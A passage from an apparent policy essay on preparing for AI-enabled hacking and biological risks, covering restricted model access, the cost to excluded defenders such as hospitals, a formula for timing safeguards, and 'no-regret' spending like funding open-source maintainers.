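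June's restrictions show that a government can delay a release even when it cannot delay a capability's arrival. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, which could lengthen the buffer only if no rival offered anything similar and defenders used the time. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement works. The administration was still refusing to disclose details in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

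### The cost of being shut out

Managed access excludes far more defenders than it admits. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At most about one in a thousand of them were members.

The first members were mostly large American companies with strong security teams. Ee and Kraprayoon worry more about hospitals, utilities and ports, which often run old systems and cannot match what banks pay security specialists. For years many of them escaped attack because skilled hackers were scarce. Once AI can hack cheaply, that scarcity no longer protects them. Security companies also have little incentive to serve such a small and varied market.

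Those left out still get some of the benefit. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, which is a good reason to admit widely used suppliers first. But a hospital that uses specialised software may get no help from those suppliers, and it still has to test and install each update without interrupting care.

Restrictions on access also hurt security researchers. The Hacker News describes the results Anthropic reported for its Opus 5.5 model on 50 simulated attack tasks. The model's safeguards blocked every task for users without verified access. In the first of the three new tiers, meant for defensive work, they blocked 46. In the second, which allows authorised attacks on a client's systems, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without any safeguards. Some of this blocking is intended, since the tasks imitate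 attacks. But an independent researcher who does not qualify for the second tier cannot do this work with the model or check most of Anthropic's claims about it. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra have a similar effect.

Ee and Kraprayoon add that holding a model back delays its benefits outside security. These losses continue as long as the restrictions do, while each extra month of head start prevents less harm because defenders have already dealt with the worst flaws they know of. A developer should therefore widen access once another month of restriction would prevent less harm than the loss it imposes on everyone shut out. For advanced hacking functions, that point may not come until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

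### Spending that is useful whichever forecast is right

If a safeguard's lead time is longer than the buffer, a government has to start work before the danger is clear. Starting early is easier to justify if the safeguard is also useful against ordinary dangers. Policy analysts call such spending "no-regret", or "low-regret" if it might still waste a little money. IFP applied a similar test to its proposals on automated research.

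The start-date formula can include these everyday benefits. If b is the monthly benefit that a safeguard brings whether or not the AI danger arrives, its net running cost is c − b, and the best ready date is when

F(r) = (c − b)/h

Suppose, with invented figures, that a disease-monitoring network costs $10 million a month to run and would prevent $20 million a month of additional harm once AI could help novices make biological weapons. If it has no other benefit, it should be ready by the time the chance that AI can do this reaches 50%. If it also prevents $6 million a month of harm from natural outbreaks, it should be ready by the time the chance reaches 20%. If this everyday benefit is $10 million a month or more, it should be ready as soon as possible, whatever the forecast. The government could still regret the project if the everyday benefits don't also cover the cost of building it.

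Basic computer security passes this test most clearly. Anthropic recommends faster updates, multifactor authentication and thorough logs, which also protect against human hackers and do not depend on any one patch arriving in time. Rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common type of programming error, takes longer but deals with many flaws at once. A large share of the flaws Anthropic has published are of this type.

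Several of Toner's suggestions for biology pass as well. Disease monitoring, vaccines that work against many strains and the capacity to produce treatments quickly would all be useful in a natural pandemic. Stockpiles of protective equipment probably pass too, although some of the equipment expires and needs replacing. Screening orders for synthetic DNA has little value against natural disease, so the case for it depends more on the forecast. But it probably costs little to run compared with the harm it could prevent, which is a reason to have it early.

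Restricting access to models or forcing their withdrawal is not justified early, because both measures have large downsides and bring little benefit if the danger arrives late. Governments can still prepare the legal powers and testing staff these measures would need.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments that do not invest heavily in resilience now will have to take harsher and less effective measures later. Ee and Kraprayoon propose a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The government would choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. It already has a small programme of this kind, worth more than $40 million, that is developing automated patching for hospitals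 and testing it on simulated hospital networks.

Even low-regret projects compete for the same specialists, so governments must decide which to do first. The evidence from Project Glasswing suggests starting with the people who fix open-source software. In the spring of 2026, companies used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Their weekly rate was about 30 times that of open-source maintainers, who later patched flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Paying more maintainers would start reducing the backlog of unpatched flaws now, long before anyone finishes replacing old equipment.
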